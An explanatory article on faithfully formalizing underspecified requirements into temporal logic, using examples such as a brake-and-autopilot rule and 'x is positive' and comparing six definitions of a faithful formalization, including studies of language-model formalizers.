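# Faithful Formalization of Underspecified Requirements

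## Requirements, formulas and the ways a text leaves its meaning open

Requirements formalization is the translation of requirements, ordinary-language statements of what a system must do, into formulas a machine can check. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that uses logic and proof to establish how hardware and software behave. Engineers use it mostly where a failure could kill someone, as in aircraft control or medical devices. The translator, or formalizer, may be a person or a large language model.

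Every step after the translation depends on it. Rozier (2016), writing about aerospace, described this dependence as "garbage in, garbage out" and judged specification to be arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems. A formalization should therefore be faithful, which means that the formula should mean what the requirement means. But many requirements are underspecified. Their text does not settle whether the system may behave in a certain way, so there may be no single meaning for the formula to match.

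### From a sentence to a set of behaviours

A formal specification is a formula, or a set of formulas, with exact semantics that states which behaviours a system may show. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in their report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, define formal specifications as mathematically precise descriptions of a system's behaviour or properties. A small example comes from Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, who work on dialysis machines. One of their requirements calls for an alarm if a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. As a formula:

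(bolus_active ∧ volume > 400) → alarm_active

Here ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". In this simple setting, a behaviour is one assignment of values to the three variables. The formula forbids "bolus active, 450 mL, alarm silent". With the bolus active at 350 mL, it allows the alarm either to stay silent or to sound, because an "if … then" formula places no limit on what happens when its condition is false. The set of all behaviours that a formula allows is its denotation. Two formulas can look different but have the same denotation, and choosing between them is then a matter of style. If their denotations differ, at least one behaviour is allowed by one formula and forbidden by the other. This is called a distinguishing behaviour.

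An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers and truth values and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. If one does, the solver returns it as an example; otherwise, it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. To compare two candidate translations, an engineer gives the solver a formula stating that the first holds and the second does not, then swaps the two and repeats. Any example the solver returns is a distinguishing behaviour.

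Verification shows that a system satisfies a formal specification, while validation establishes that the specification describes what the people concerned want. An engineer could correctly prove that the pump's software sounds the alarm in every state above 400 mL even if the nurses needed the alarm at 300 mL. Hall and Eiers warn that verification can succeed while checking the wrong specification. Faithfulness is only part of validation, because a formula can perfectly match a requirement that its author should never have written.

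### Behaviour over time

The alarm rule concerns a single moment, but many requirements involve order and delay, and these are usually formalized in linear temporal logic (LTL). In LTL, a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states, each of which specifies which basic propositions are true at that moment. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, follow the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in treating the meaning of a formula as a function that assigns true or false to each such sequence. The formula's denotation is then the set of sequences assigned true.

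LTL adds four operators to ordinary logic.

| Operator | Symbol | Holds in a given state when |
|---|---|---|
| always | G p | p holds in this state and in every later one |
| next | X p | p holds in the state immediately after this one |
| eventually | F p | p holds in this state or in some later one |
| until | p U q | q holds in this state or in some later one, and p holds in every state from this one up to that point |

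In LTL, p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen eventually. The English word "until" often doesn't imply this. Someone who says "wait here until I call" has not promised to call. The weak until operator, p W q, expresses this looser sense, since it also holds when q never happens and p continues forever.

### The brake and the autopilot

Kang and colleagues (2026) use the following requirement to illustrate an interactive procedure for finding out what an author meant: "If the pilot engages the manual brake, the system must disable the autopilot mode." At least three formulas are plausible translations of this requirement, even though it looks very clear. In these formulas, e stands for "brake engaged", a for "autopilot on", and ¬ for "not".

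- The same-state formula, G(e → ¬a): in every state in which the brake is on, the autopilot is off.
- The next-state formula, G(e → X¬a): whenever the brake is on, the autopilot is off one state later.
- The until formula, G(e → (¬a U ¬e)): whenever the brake is on, the autopilot stays off until the brake comes off.

A few very short behaviours are enough to pull them apart. In each row below the last state repeats forever.

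| Behaviour | Same-state | Next-state | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake and autopilot both on; then both off | forbids | allows | forbids |
| brake on, autopilot off; then brake off, autopilot on | allows | forbids | allows |
| brake on, autopilot off, with no further change | allows | allows | forbids |

In the top row, the system takes one step to react. An engineer who thinks of software sampling its inputs will see that delay as inevitable and harmless, and the next-state formula as the obvious translation, but one who thinks of a rule that the machine must never break will see the delay as a violation. Neither formula's denotation contains the other's, because the next-state formula also forbids some behavior that the same-state formula allows. In the middle row, for example, the pilot holds the brake for a single state, with the autopilot off, and the autopilot comes on in the next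 state. This satisfies the same-state formula but violates the next-state formula.

The bottom row looks odd. Why would a formula about autopilots forbid a vehicle that stands with its brake on and its autopilot off? The answer is that the until formula is the same-state formula with an extra duty attached:

G(e → (¬a U ¬e)) is equivalent to G(e → ¬a) ∧ G(e → F¬e)

To check this, suppose the until formula holds and take any state in which the brake is on. The brake must be off in some later state, and the autopilot must be off in every state from the chosen one until then. So the autopilot is off in the chosen state, which gives the same-state formula, and the brake eventually comes off, which gives G(e → F¬e). Conversely, suppose both formulas on the right hold, and take any state in which the brake is on. The brake eventually comes off, so consider the first later state in which it is off.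 The brake is on in every state from the chosen one until then, so by the same-state formula the autopilot is off in all of those states, which gives ¬a U ¬e.

So the until formula requires the pilot to release the brake again and again for as long as the system runs. The requirement doesn't include this duty. Worse, no autopilot software can carry it out, because it falls on the pilot.

The weak until removes the requirement that the brake eventually come off. G(e → (¬a W ¬e)) still forces the autopilot off in any state with the brake on. If the brake never comes off, which is the case that W allows and the strong until rules out, the same-state formula, G(e → ¬a), also keeps the autopilot off forever. The weak version therefore has the same denotation as the same-state formula, so only two of the three candidates remain as serious readings.

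Someone who writes U may mean W. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people's understanding of LTL in four rounds over two years. Half of the 57 students in one round read U in its weak sense, as did 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud in a later round. All of them had taken lectures on LTL. Two of 29 researchers with previous exposure to the logic made the same mistake, and that figure may be low because each researcher saw only nine questions. So when someone translates the brake requirement into the until formula, confusion about U is a better first guess than a considered view about pilots and their brakes.

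### Ambiguity

The choice between the same-state and the next-state formula is an example of ambiguity, which means that the text has a few distinct readings. A reading is one exact meaning that a competent reader could reasonably give the text. An ambiguous text therefore yields a short list of candidate formulas, and for each pair, some behaviour satisfies one formula but not the other.

Fischbach and colleagues measured how much practitioners disagree about "if … then" sentences like this one. They showed 104 practitioners twelve conditional sentences, taken from or modelled on documents by Mercedes-Benz, NASA and ESA, and asked when the consequence should occur. Of the 1,248 answers, 29.8% were "simultaneously" and 20.1% "immediately after", which correspond to the same-state and next-state formulas. Another 37.1% were "at some indefinite point after", which for the brake would give G(e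 → F¬a), a formula that allows the autopilot to work against the brake for an hour before switching off. In the remaining 13%, participants considered timing irrelevant. Agreement varied between sentences. There was substantial agreement that "while" means simultaneity, and the least agreement about "if" and "when": for one sentence with "when", 34 people chose simultaneous, 43 the next state and 19 some later point. Almost all the participants worked in Germany and were not native speakers of English, so the shares might differ elsewhere, but Fischbach and colleagues reasonably reply that non-native readers are normal in most projects.

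Smaller details than the timing of a conditional can also be ambiguous, such as whether a range includes its endpoints. Hall and Eiers had a language model translate a temperature range for dialysis fluid, from 33°C to 40°C, several times. One translation included both endpoints, one excluded both, and one excluded 33 and included 40. The solver produced two distinguishing behaviours, a fluid at exactly 33°C and a fluid at exactly 40°C.

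Ambiguity can also arise in the choice of propositions, before anyone has written an operator. Greenman and colleagues asked their students to translate a sentence containing the phrase "Blue will turn on", meaning that a blue light is on now or at some later time. Some students wrote a formula for a light that is off now and on later, and the researchers classified these answers as a "reasonable variant". They counted 18 such answers in one round and, after rewording the questions, one in the next, which had far fewer answers overall. The brake requirement is ambiguous in a similar way. The verb "engages" describes an event, the moment at which the brake goes on, while e describes a state that lasts. If the requirement concerns only the event, the system must switch the autopilot off at that moment, but the autopilot may return two states later with the brake still on. All three candidates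 forbid that return, because the formalizer settled the question by choosing e.

### Vagueness

A vague requirement contains a term with no sharp boundary. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of automatic translation into LTL, includes an industrial requirement for an aircraft control system among its reported failures. On receiving a verified waypoint command, the system should "as soon as possible initiate the heading adjustment function" and ultimately bring the deviation angle below 2 degrees. The requirement sets an exact limit for the angle but none for the delay.

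If c means "command received" and h means "heading adjustment starts", then every number d gives a candidate of the form "whenever c, then h within d milliseconds". The candidates are nested, so the formula for 51 milliseconds allows everything that the formula for 50 allows. For any two candidates, a response that arrives between their deadlines is a distinguishing behaviour, but showing it to the author may not help much. An author who knows that 10 milliseconds is fine and a minute is not may have no view on 480 against 500. The author can usually point to a candidate when the text is ambiguous, but when it is vague somebody has to choose a number, and the text gives no reason to prefer that number to nearby ones.

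Plain LTL can avoid the number in two ways, but both distort the requirement. G(c → Fh) accepts any finite delay, so the aircraft could wait until it had run out of fuel. G(c → Xh) requires h in the next state, so the safety limit is implicitly set by the length of a state in the model, which is usually chosen for technical convenience.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* attributes the failure to the missing timing, which it says the model cannot resolve without understanding the domain. That may be right for this requirement. If every avionics engineer knows the response time that such a function must meet, the requirement merely leaves out a shared assumption. But domain knowledge cannot recover a number that does not exist. It also does not remove the many cases that Jackson (1997) describes in *The meaning of requirements*, where people agree completely on what a term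 means but are still unsure whether something falls under it.

### Deliberate latitude

Sometimes a requirement's author leaves a choice open on purpose because any option will do. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which studies translation into a relative of LTL for signals in continuous time, gives the example of a vehicle that must have "either the service brake or the spring-applied parking brake" ready for use at every moment. With s and p for the two brakes and ∨ for "or", the right formula is G(s ∨ p), which allows the service brake alone, the parking brake alone, or both.

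A small language model translated this requirement as G(s ∧ p), which requires both brakes to be available at all times. It was then told that at least one brake had to be available, but not necessarily both. It repeated the same formula four more times and gave one unreadable output before producing ∨ in the seventh round. The stricter formula would reject a vehicle whose parking brake is being repaired, which the author had decided was acceptable. It can still seem cautious, because any system that satisfies it also satisfies the requirement.

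When a requirement gives latitude, its author accepts either option, and joining the options with "or" gives the correct formula. When a requirement is ambiguous, the author meant one of two readings but the text does not reveal which, so joining the readings with "or" gives a formula that nobody meant. For example, a formula that accepts any system satisfying either the same-state or the next-state candidate allows the one-step delay that one possible author wanted to forbid. It also allows the autopilot to come on the instant the pilot lets go of the brake, which the other possible author wanted to forbid.

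### Missing assumptions

The brake requirement does not specify when the autopilot may come back on, which is a larger gap than any so far. All three candidates allow a behaviour in which the pilot brakes with the autopilot off, then releases the brake, and one state later the autopilot switches itself on and stays on. If the author expected the pilot to remain in charge after braking, all three are wrong.

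A repaired requirement might read: if the pilot engages the manual brake, the system must disable the autopilot mode and keep it off until the pilot re-engages it. The repair needs a new proposition, r, for "pilot re-engages". Since a pilot may never want the autopilot again, the weak until is the right operator:

G(e → (¬a W r))

No formula built from e and a alone could have expressed this. Suppose two behaviours each begin with the brake on and the autopilot off, followed by a state with both off, and then the autopilot on for good. In one, the pilot presses the re-engage switch in the third state, and in the other, nobody presses it. The repaired formula allows the behaviour with the switch press and forbids the one without. But e and a have the same values in each state of both behaviours, and the truth of an LTL formula depends only on the propositions that occur in it, so every formula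 in the old vocabulary must allow both or forbid both. G(e → ¬a) allows both. The stronger formula G(e → G¬a), which keeps the autopilot off permanently after braking, forbids both.

If the pilot presses the switch while the brake is still on, the repaired formula, G(e → (¬a W r)), allows the autopilot to start before the brake is released. An author who wants to prevent this has to keep the same-state formula as well.

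The text of a requirement does not show whether an omission is a missing assumption or deliberate latitude. If the author does not care how the autopilot comes back on, the omission is latitude, and G(e → ¬a) may be exactly right. If the author assumed that only the pilot could turn it back on, the same sentence leaves out a condition. Fischbach and colleagues found readers split almost evenly over a similar omission when they asked what happens if the condition in an "if … then" requirement does not occur. In 51% of answers, readers judged that the requirement left this undefined, and in 46.9%, that the consequence must not occur either. Familiarity with the subject did not remove the disagreement. For an automatic car door, which everyone could be expected to understand, the figures were 45% and 54.3%.

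For the brake, the narrower of these interpretations would be G(e ↔ ¬a), under which the autopilot is off exactly when the brake is on. Hardly anyone would accept that, because it forces the autopilot on whenever the pilot is not braking. The corresponding formula is plausible for "if the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown", the opening example of Fischbach and colleagues, because most people do not want error messages without errors. The two requirements have the same grammar, so a reader can only use knowledge of autopilots and error messages to decide where to add what the text leaves unsaid.

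### Jackson and Zave's scheme

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave classified such background knowledge as domain assumptions. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, and that this work developed into the framework in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from that paper, separates statements by grammatical mood. A requirement is optative, meaning that it expresses a wish about the world. A domain assumption is indicative, meaning that it describes the world as it is whether or not anyone builds the machine. A specification is also optative, but it expresses a wish that programmers can implement directly.

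Jackson's version writes the requirement as R, the assumptions about the environment as E and the specification as S, and states the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R. Jackson's "specification" is narrower than a formal specification in general. It may mention only phenomena that the machine shares with its environment, such as sensor readings and motor switches, whereas R may concern things the machine cannot directly sense or control. Both R and S can be written as formulas, so a formalization can go wrong in either one.

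His main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch the motor and read a sensor. In this shaft, the sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels 8 more inches after the motor stops. A machine that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop a rising car 0.25 inch below the floor. If worn equipment let the car travel 12 inches instead, it would stop 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the software still satisfied its specification.

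The brake requirement follows the same pattern. The software reads a sensor, b, and has no other knowledge of the brake. If the sensor follows the brake exactly, G(e ↔ b), then the specification G(b → ¬a) entails the same-state formula. If the sensor lags by one state, so that b is true exactly when the brake was on a state earlier, the same specification entails only the next-state formula. No software that ever lets the autopilot run can then guarantee more, since the pilot may brake at any moment and the sensor reports it one state late. The choice between the two readings therefore depends partly on the hardware, and an author who insists on the same-state reading will need a different sensor.

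Jackson also describes a requirement that a lift cancel a passenger's floor request if the passenger leaves before reaching that floor. This is easy to formalize, but no program can meet it, because ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button. Similarly, the proposition r in the repaired brake requirement is usable only if the machine has an input, such as a switch, that registers the pilot's decision to re-engage.

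Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment, not the implication E ∧ S → R. Unless it is a logical truth, the implication would be one more assertion about the environment, and it might hold for reasons that nobody had written down. With the entailment, R must follow from E and S alone, so the gap in a failed proof often points to an assumption that everyone had been making. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in their university course slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

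The name is a little too strong. If the sensor follows the brake exactly, we can prove that G(b → ¬a) implies G(e → ¬a), yet the autopilot can still switch itself back on as soon as the brake is released. Checking the entailment can reveal assumptions missing from E, but not a condition missing from R, because the check takes R as given.

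## Competing definitions of a faithful formalization

The obvious definition of a faithful formalization, a formula with the same meaning as the text, has a problem with ambiguous requirements. For example, a requirement might say that a number x returned by a program "is positive". In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) point out that people use "positive" to mean above zero and, in some contexts, merely not negative. They accept both x > 0 and x ≥ 0 as faithful translations. But sameness of meaning is symmetric and transitive, so if both formulas meant the same as the sentence, they would mean the same as each other. They don't, because x = 0 satisfies only x ≥ 0.

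The same argument applies to every ambiguous requirement, since its readings differ in denotation, so we must give up at least one of the argument's assumptions. Perhaps the sentence, as its author used it, has a single meaning, in which case at most one of the two formulas is faithful. Or perhaps a formula can be faithful to a text without having the same meaning, in which case both formulas can be faithful even though they differ in meaning. There are at least six ways to define fidelity more carefully, and they give different results for x = 0.

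### Equivalence to the intended reading

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, hold on to the single meaning. They assume that every text η has a denotation ⟦η⟧, which is the set of behaviours that the user intends. If the text is ambiguous, ⟦η⟧ comes from the reading that the user has in mind. They compare it with ⟦ψ⟧, the denotation of a formula ψ, writing ⊆ for "is contained in":

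- ψ is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so that the user intends every behaviour that ψ allows.
- ψ is complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, so that ψ allows every behaviour that the user intends.
- ψ is correct if it is both sound and complete, which makes the two sets equal.

In one of their examples, a program is given a list of numbers and must return the largest index at which the list drops, meaning that the number there is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if the list never drops. Counting from zero, the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] drops only at index 1, so the right answer is 1. A language model wrote a formula that is complete, because it allows the right answer on every list, but unsound, because it also allows −1 on lists that do drop. A formula that requires the answer to be the index of the last drop is sound but incomplete, because it rejects −1 on a list that never drops.

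Neither property is very useful alone, because a formula that nothing satisfies is sound for every text, and a formula that everything satisfies is complete for every text. Unsoundness is also more likely to go unnoticed than incompleteness. Dai and colleagues describe a buggy program that scans the list backwards and stops just before index 1. It returns −1 on the list above, which the unsound formula allows. An incomplete formula would instead reject some correct programs, and a failed check usually prompts someone to look for the cause.

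The definition assumes the user has a settled view of every case. It is also hard to apply, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because only the user knows ⟦η⟧ and no program can check the equality. In their experiments, they instead count a formula as complete if it accepts a set of reference input–output pairs, and as sound if it rejects the outputs of deliberately broken programs. These are reasonable approximations, but they cover only the cases tested, and the reference outputs reflect one interpretation of the task.

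Two customers can type the same sentence and mean different things by it, so ⟦η⟧ depends on the person as well as the sentence, though the notation shows only the sentence. The definition therefore avoids the transitivity argument, because x > 0 and x ≥ 0 cannot both be correct for the same person. But if someone writes "x is positive" without ever having thought about zero, there may be no fact about whether 0 belongs to ⟦η⟧, and therefore no answer to which formula is correct.

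### A match with some admissible reading

Liu and colleagues instead drop the requirement that the formalization have the same meaning as the text. In their problem statement, they ask for "a faithful formal translation", and they explain that they do not ask for *the* authoritative one because natural language is inherently ambiguous. They leave the meaning of "faithful" to intuition. A natural exact definition is that ψ is faithful if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the text. Under this definition, x > 0 and x ≥ 0 are both faithful, and x < 0 is not.

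Another of their examples is "the red light is on until the blue light comes on". This leaves open whether the red light then goes off or stays on, and they count a formula for either reading as faithful.

Applying this definition requires deciding which readings are admissible. Liu and colleagues approximate this decision with a language model, which describes the formula in English, compares the description with the original sentence clause by clause, and gives a score from −1 to 1. They want the comparison to overlook details that the original sentence does not clearly specify. An earlier version tested more directly whether one English text followed from the other, but it was too sensitive to phrasing. Because of the tolerance for unspecified details, two formulas for a sentence about inserting an element into a list both received the full score of 1, although they disagree when the inserted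 element is null, the programming value that represents the absence of an object.

The definition is too permissive. If the author meant to exclude zero, x ≥ 0 is wrong but still counts as faithful. Two teams could formalize the same sentence faithfully and build incompatible parts, such as a function that may return 0 and a program that divides by the result. The definition can rule out some formulas, but it provides no way to choose among the rest. Liu and colleagues evidently agree that a choice is needed, since their tool, Monty, then asks the user about a case on which two candidates differ.

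### Equivalence to a reference formula

Liu and colleagues switched to a stricter definition when they evaluated the tool. They assembled 541 tasks, each pairing an English sentence with a reference formula, and counted an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to that formula. Benchmarks commonly use this definition, under which a formula ψ is faithful when it has the same denotation as the reference formula ρ.

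The great advantage of comparing a formalization with a benchmark's reference formula is that a machine can often do the checking. Dai and colleagues mention one such score, BEq+, which looks for machine-checked proofs that the two formulas imply each other. Nobody has to judge what the text means at that stage, because the benchmark's creators have already done so.

The quality of the definition therefore depends on where the reference came from. In 416 of the 541 tasks, a language model wrote the English sentence from the formula, and in another 39 a member of the research team did. If the formula came first, it is the meaning the sentence was written to express, so this definition agrees with equivalence to the intended reading. For industrial requirements, the sentence usually comes first. Even when the formula comes first, the writer may lose a detail in translation, and a formalizer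 who reads the sentence carefully can then be marked wrong.

Task 154 in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, has two plausible readings, and the benchmark's reference program follows only one. The task is to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. A rotation moves letters from the front of a word to the back. The description does not mention an empty second word. For "abc" and the empty word, the reference program returns True. Dai and colleagues found that a language model also wrote formulas requiring False, which they consider a plausible interpretation too. Scoring against the reference would count the formulas requiring False as errors.

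A reference can also be wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from a linear algebra textbook in which the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. The reference formula in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, covered only the complex numbers until expert reviewers judged it unfaithful and corrected it. Before the correction, a translation that covered both cases would have failed the test even though it was more faithful than the reference. Audits have found other references with missing or added conditions.

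### Phrase-by-phrase alignment

For Feng and colleagues, a formula must match a sentence's context as well as the sentence itself. Each item in their benchmark, FaithAlign, contains a target sentence, passages from the source that explain its terms, any unstated assumptions needed to determine its meaning, a target formula, and the formal definitions the formula relies on. The formulas are written in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check.

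An annotator links each piece of the informal material to the piece of the formal material that corresponds to it. One end of a link may be empty, as when the text states a condition that the formula omits. Each link then gets a label:

- faithful, if both ends express the same mathematical content, or if a piece with no counterpart does not need one (a passing comment, for example);
- unfaithful, if the content differs or a necessary counterpart is missing;
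- undecidable, if reasonable interpretations would lead to different labels and the available material does not settle which is right.

A formula is unfaithful if any of its links is unfaithful. If no link is unfaithful but at least one is undecidable, the formula is undecidable. Otherwise it is faithful.

One of their items, Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, closely resembles "x is positive". The Lean formula covers every triangle with the two named sides equal, including equilateral triangles. If the item includes the assumption that "isosceles" means at least two equal sides, the formula is faithful. If the assumption is that it means exactly two equal sides, as in Euclid's own definition, the formula is unfaithful because it covers triangles that the text excludes. If neither assumption is recorded, the formula's faithfulness is undecidable. The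 transitivity argument does not apply because the annotator compares the formula with a sentence and an assumption that together have only one meaning.

Four specialists in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months annotating 460 items from existing collections. The items contain 4,982 links, of which 25.5% involve context or assumptions. Only 750 links are unfaithful, but they make 296 of the 460 formulas unfaithful.

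Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on these items, and GPT-6 Astra did best at finding defects. Its overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over the faithful and the unfaithful formulas. However, it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective formulas, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Its defect F1 score, which combines the share of reported defects that were real with the share of real defects that it reported, was 47.8%. Some of the shortfall comes from strict matching of the links. When one predicted link was allowed to cover several annotated ones, the F1 score rose to 55.8%, and the share of defective formulas with every defect found rose to 39.2%. Under either scoring method, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model found every defect.

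For underspecification, the more informative test is FaithAlign-Gap, a companion set of 146 items without the informal context and assumptions. The correct verdict becomes "undecidable" for 85 of them, and Astra recognized only 28.2% of these. Yet when given material that fixed first one reading and then the opposite one, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of the 85 cases. Without that material, it usually chose its own interpretation, and for the isosceles triangle it answered "faithful" in all three attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 recognized nearly as many of the undecidable items (25.9%), but it judged only 63.1% of the same items correctly with the original context, so some of its successes may have been luck.

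The "undecidable" label depends on which interpretations the annotators consider reasonable, and they were sometimes generous. One item, about a rule of logic, counts as undecidable because the text alone does not rule out a language with uncountably many predicate symbols. A stricter annotator might have called the formula faithful. Alignment therefore relies on the same judgment about which readings are admissible as the definition that accepts any admissible reading, although it does record that judgment. It is also less clear how well alignment would work outside mathematics, because textbooks tend to define their terms somewhere, whereas an industrial requirement may have no definition for an annotator to quote.

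### Exactly the acceptable outputs

A different starting point is to ask what the author would accept. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, define a task T by a space M of possible outputs, a set of explicit constraints and a set of implicit ones. The implicit constraints are those that the user expects to hold in context but does not state. The denotation of the task is

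⟦T⟧ = { y ∈ M : y satisfies every explicit and every implicit constraint }

An output is acceptable if it belongs to the set ⟦T⟧. Wagner and colleagues write mainly about images, code and music, and do not define a faithful formula, but under a simple extension of their definition, a formula is faithful if it allows exactly the outputs in ⟦T⟧.

This resembles equivalence to the intended reading but differs in how the set is determined. Wagner and colleagues distinguish the single output a user envisions from the possibly much larger set of outputs the user would accept. Someone who asks for a bar chart may picture blue bars but be happy with green ones.

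They also distinguish two reasons for leaving something unsaid. In pragmatic underspecification, the speaker has preferences and expects the listener to infer them, so a wrong guess is a failure. In indifferent underspecification, the speaker finds several outcomes equally acceptable. Some cases that look indifferent are pragmatic. For example, a user may discover a preference only after seeing a result, and a manager who says "handle the deployment" leaves the details to an engineer's judgment but would not accept just any result.

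Under this definition, a formula is faithful if and only if it leaves open what the author left open. The formula G(s ∧ p) is therefore unfaithful to the requirement that the vehicle have either of two brakes ready, because it is sound but incomplete.

Wagner and colleagues argue that translation into a formal language often forces such choices. They compare it to translating an English sentence about a nurse into a language with grammatical gender, where the translator must either pick a gender or add words to say that it is unspecified. The comparison fits programs, which have to do something definite, better than it fits logical specifications, because a formula can describe many behaviours without choosing among them. For example, G(s ∨ p) leaves both options open and is no longer than G(s ∧ p).

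The main difficulty is that implicit constraints are as hard to observe as intentions. A user who discovers preferences along the way may not start with a complete set of acceptable outputs, so a formula that is faithful to what the user wants at first could become unfaithful later.

### Supervaluation

Philosophers studied the meaning of imprecise sentences long before language models were used to formalize them. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) asks when a sentence containing a vague word such as "bald" is true. In his approach, called supervaluation, he considers every admissible way of making the language completely precise (a "sharpening"). The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

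Applied to requirements, which Fine does not discuss, it means that a system must do something only if every admissible sharpening of the text requires it. If the sharpenings are the formulas r₁ to rₙ, two combinations of them matter:

- r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₙ allows the behaviours that comply on every sharpening.
- r₁ ∨ … ∨ rₙ allows the behaviours that comply on at least one, so anything it forbids is a definite breach.

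The "or" formula captures everything the text definitely requires, because an obligation follows from the formula exactly when it follows from every sharpening. Behaviours that satisfy the "or" formula but violate the "and" formula are neither definitely compliant nor definitely in breach. If a text has only one sharpening, the two formulas coincide.

Extending the usual truth tables with a third truth value, "indefinite", does not work. Fine shows why with a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes the blob both, but "the blob is pink and pink" is indefinite, because it just repeats "the blob is pink". A truth table for "and" must give a single result for two indefinite inputs, so it cannot get both sentences right.

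Requirements have connections of this kind too. Consider "print 'credit' if x is positive and 'debit' otherwise". At x = 0, neither output is definitely required, because "positive" can be read as including or excluding zero. But the program must print one of them on either reading, so a program that prints nothing definitely violates the requirement.

The difficulty is in deciding which sharpenings are admissible, because Fine treats admissibility as a basic notion and does not define it further. Suppose the admissible deadlines for "as soon as possible" run up to 500 milliseconds. A response after 501 milliseconds is then a definite breach and one after 499 is not, which is the kind of sharp boundary the phrase was supposed to lack. In a later paper, Fine departs from supervaluation and raises a similar objection, that the approach only moves the sharp line from between the bald and the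 not bald to between the definitely bald and the not definitely bald.

His replacement locates vagueness in a whole series of cases, such as a row of men who each have slightly more hair than the last. A word is indeterminate over the series if every complete list of yes-or-no answers for it is false. If he is right, no formula can have the same meaning as a vague requirement, because a formula gives a complete list of yes-or-no answers.

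### What happens at x = 0

The table shows how all six definitions apply to "x is positive" if x > 0 and x ≥ 0 are the only admissible readings and the reference formula is one of them.

| Definition | x > 0 | x ≥ 0 | The case x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | correct if the author meant to exclude zero; sound but incomplete if not | correct if the author meant to include zero; complete but unsound if not | depends on what the author had in mind |
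| Some admissible reading | faithful | faithful | depends on which formula the formalizer picks |
| Reference formula | faithful if the reference is x > 0 | faithful if the reference is x ≥ 0 | depends on the benchmark's authors |
| Phrase alignment | undecidable until context or an assumption defines "positive" | undecidable until context or an assumption defines "positive" | open until someone supplies the definition |
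| Acceptable outputs | faithful if the author would reject zero | faithful if the author would accept zero | depends on what the author would tolerate |
| Supervaluation | allows the values that comply on every reading | allows the values that comply on at least one reading | neither compliance nor breach |

The definitions can disagree only about 0, but they can do so even when all the facts about the author are known. For example, an author might have "above zero" in mind but, when shown a result of 0, say that it is fine. Equivalence to the intended reading then favours x > 0, while the acceptable-outputs definition favours x ≥ 0.

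In the supervaluation row, x > 0 implies x ≥ 0, so joining the two readings with "and" gives x > 0 and joining them with "or" gives x ≥ 0. Both combinations are therefore readings themselves, which is unusual. For the brake, neither the same-state formula nor the next-state formula implies the other, so neither combination matches either reading.

Fine would probably also object to calling "positive" vague. He uses an invented word, "nice", to separate vagueness from ambiguity. In one version, a number is nice if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. The definition leaves the numbers in between undecided, so "nice" is vague and has too little meaning. In the other version, "nice" has two separate definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", so it is ambiguous and has too much meaning. "Positive" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean "above 0" or "0 or above". Making a vague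 word more precise extends its meaning to cases that were open. But whoever wrote an ambiguous sentence may already have chosen a meaning, and treating zero as an open case ignores that choice.

Someone who cannot find out what the author meant might cautiously choose x > 0, since a program that returns only numbers above zero satisfies both readings. This works only because the sentence restricts the program's output. In "if x is positive, sound the alarm", "positive" is part of the condition, so a program must also sound the alarm at zero to satisfy both readings, and the cautious formula is (x ≥ 0) → alarm. If the author does not care whether the alarm sounds at zero, the requirement is weaker, (x > 0) → alarm.

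### Which definitions fit which kind of underspecification

For an **ambiguous** requirement, equivalence to the intended reading is the right standard if the author had a reading in mind and can still be asked about it. Alignment then gives the same verdict and records the assumption in writing. Until someone asks the author, requiring a formula to match some admissible reading is a useful filter, because it removes formulas that nobody could have meant. Supervaluation is a fallback when the author can't be reached, as long as people treat the result as what the readings have in common and not as a translation. A reference formula is trustworthy only if the benchmark's creators checked that the text has one reading, or listed a formula for each reading.

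Equivalence to the intended reading works for a **vague** requirement only if the vague word stands for a number that everyone in the field knows. A formula can match some reading, but the choice of reading is arbitrary, and so is the choice of a single deadline for a reference formula. Alignment gives "undecidable" until someone chooses a number and adds it to the assumptions. Supervaluation handles clear cases well, but somebody still has to set the range of admissible deadlines. The acceptable-outputs definition works if the author has delegated the choice to an engineer and will accept what the engineer chooses.

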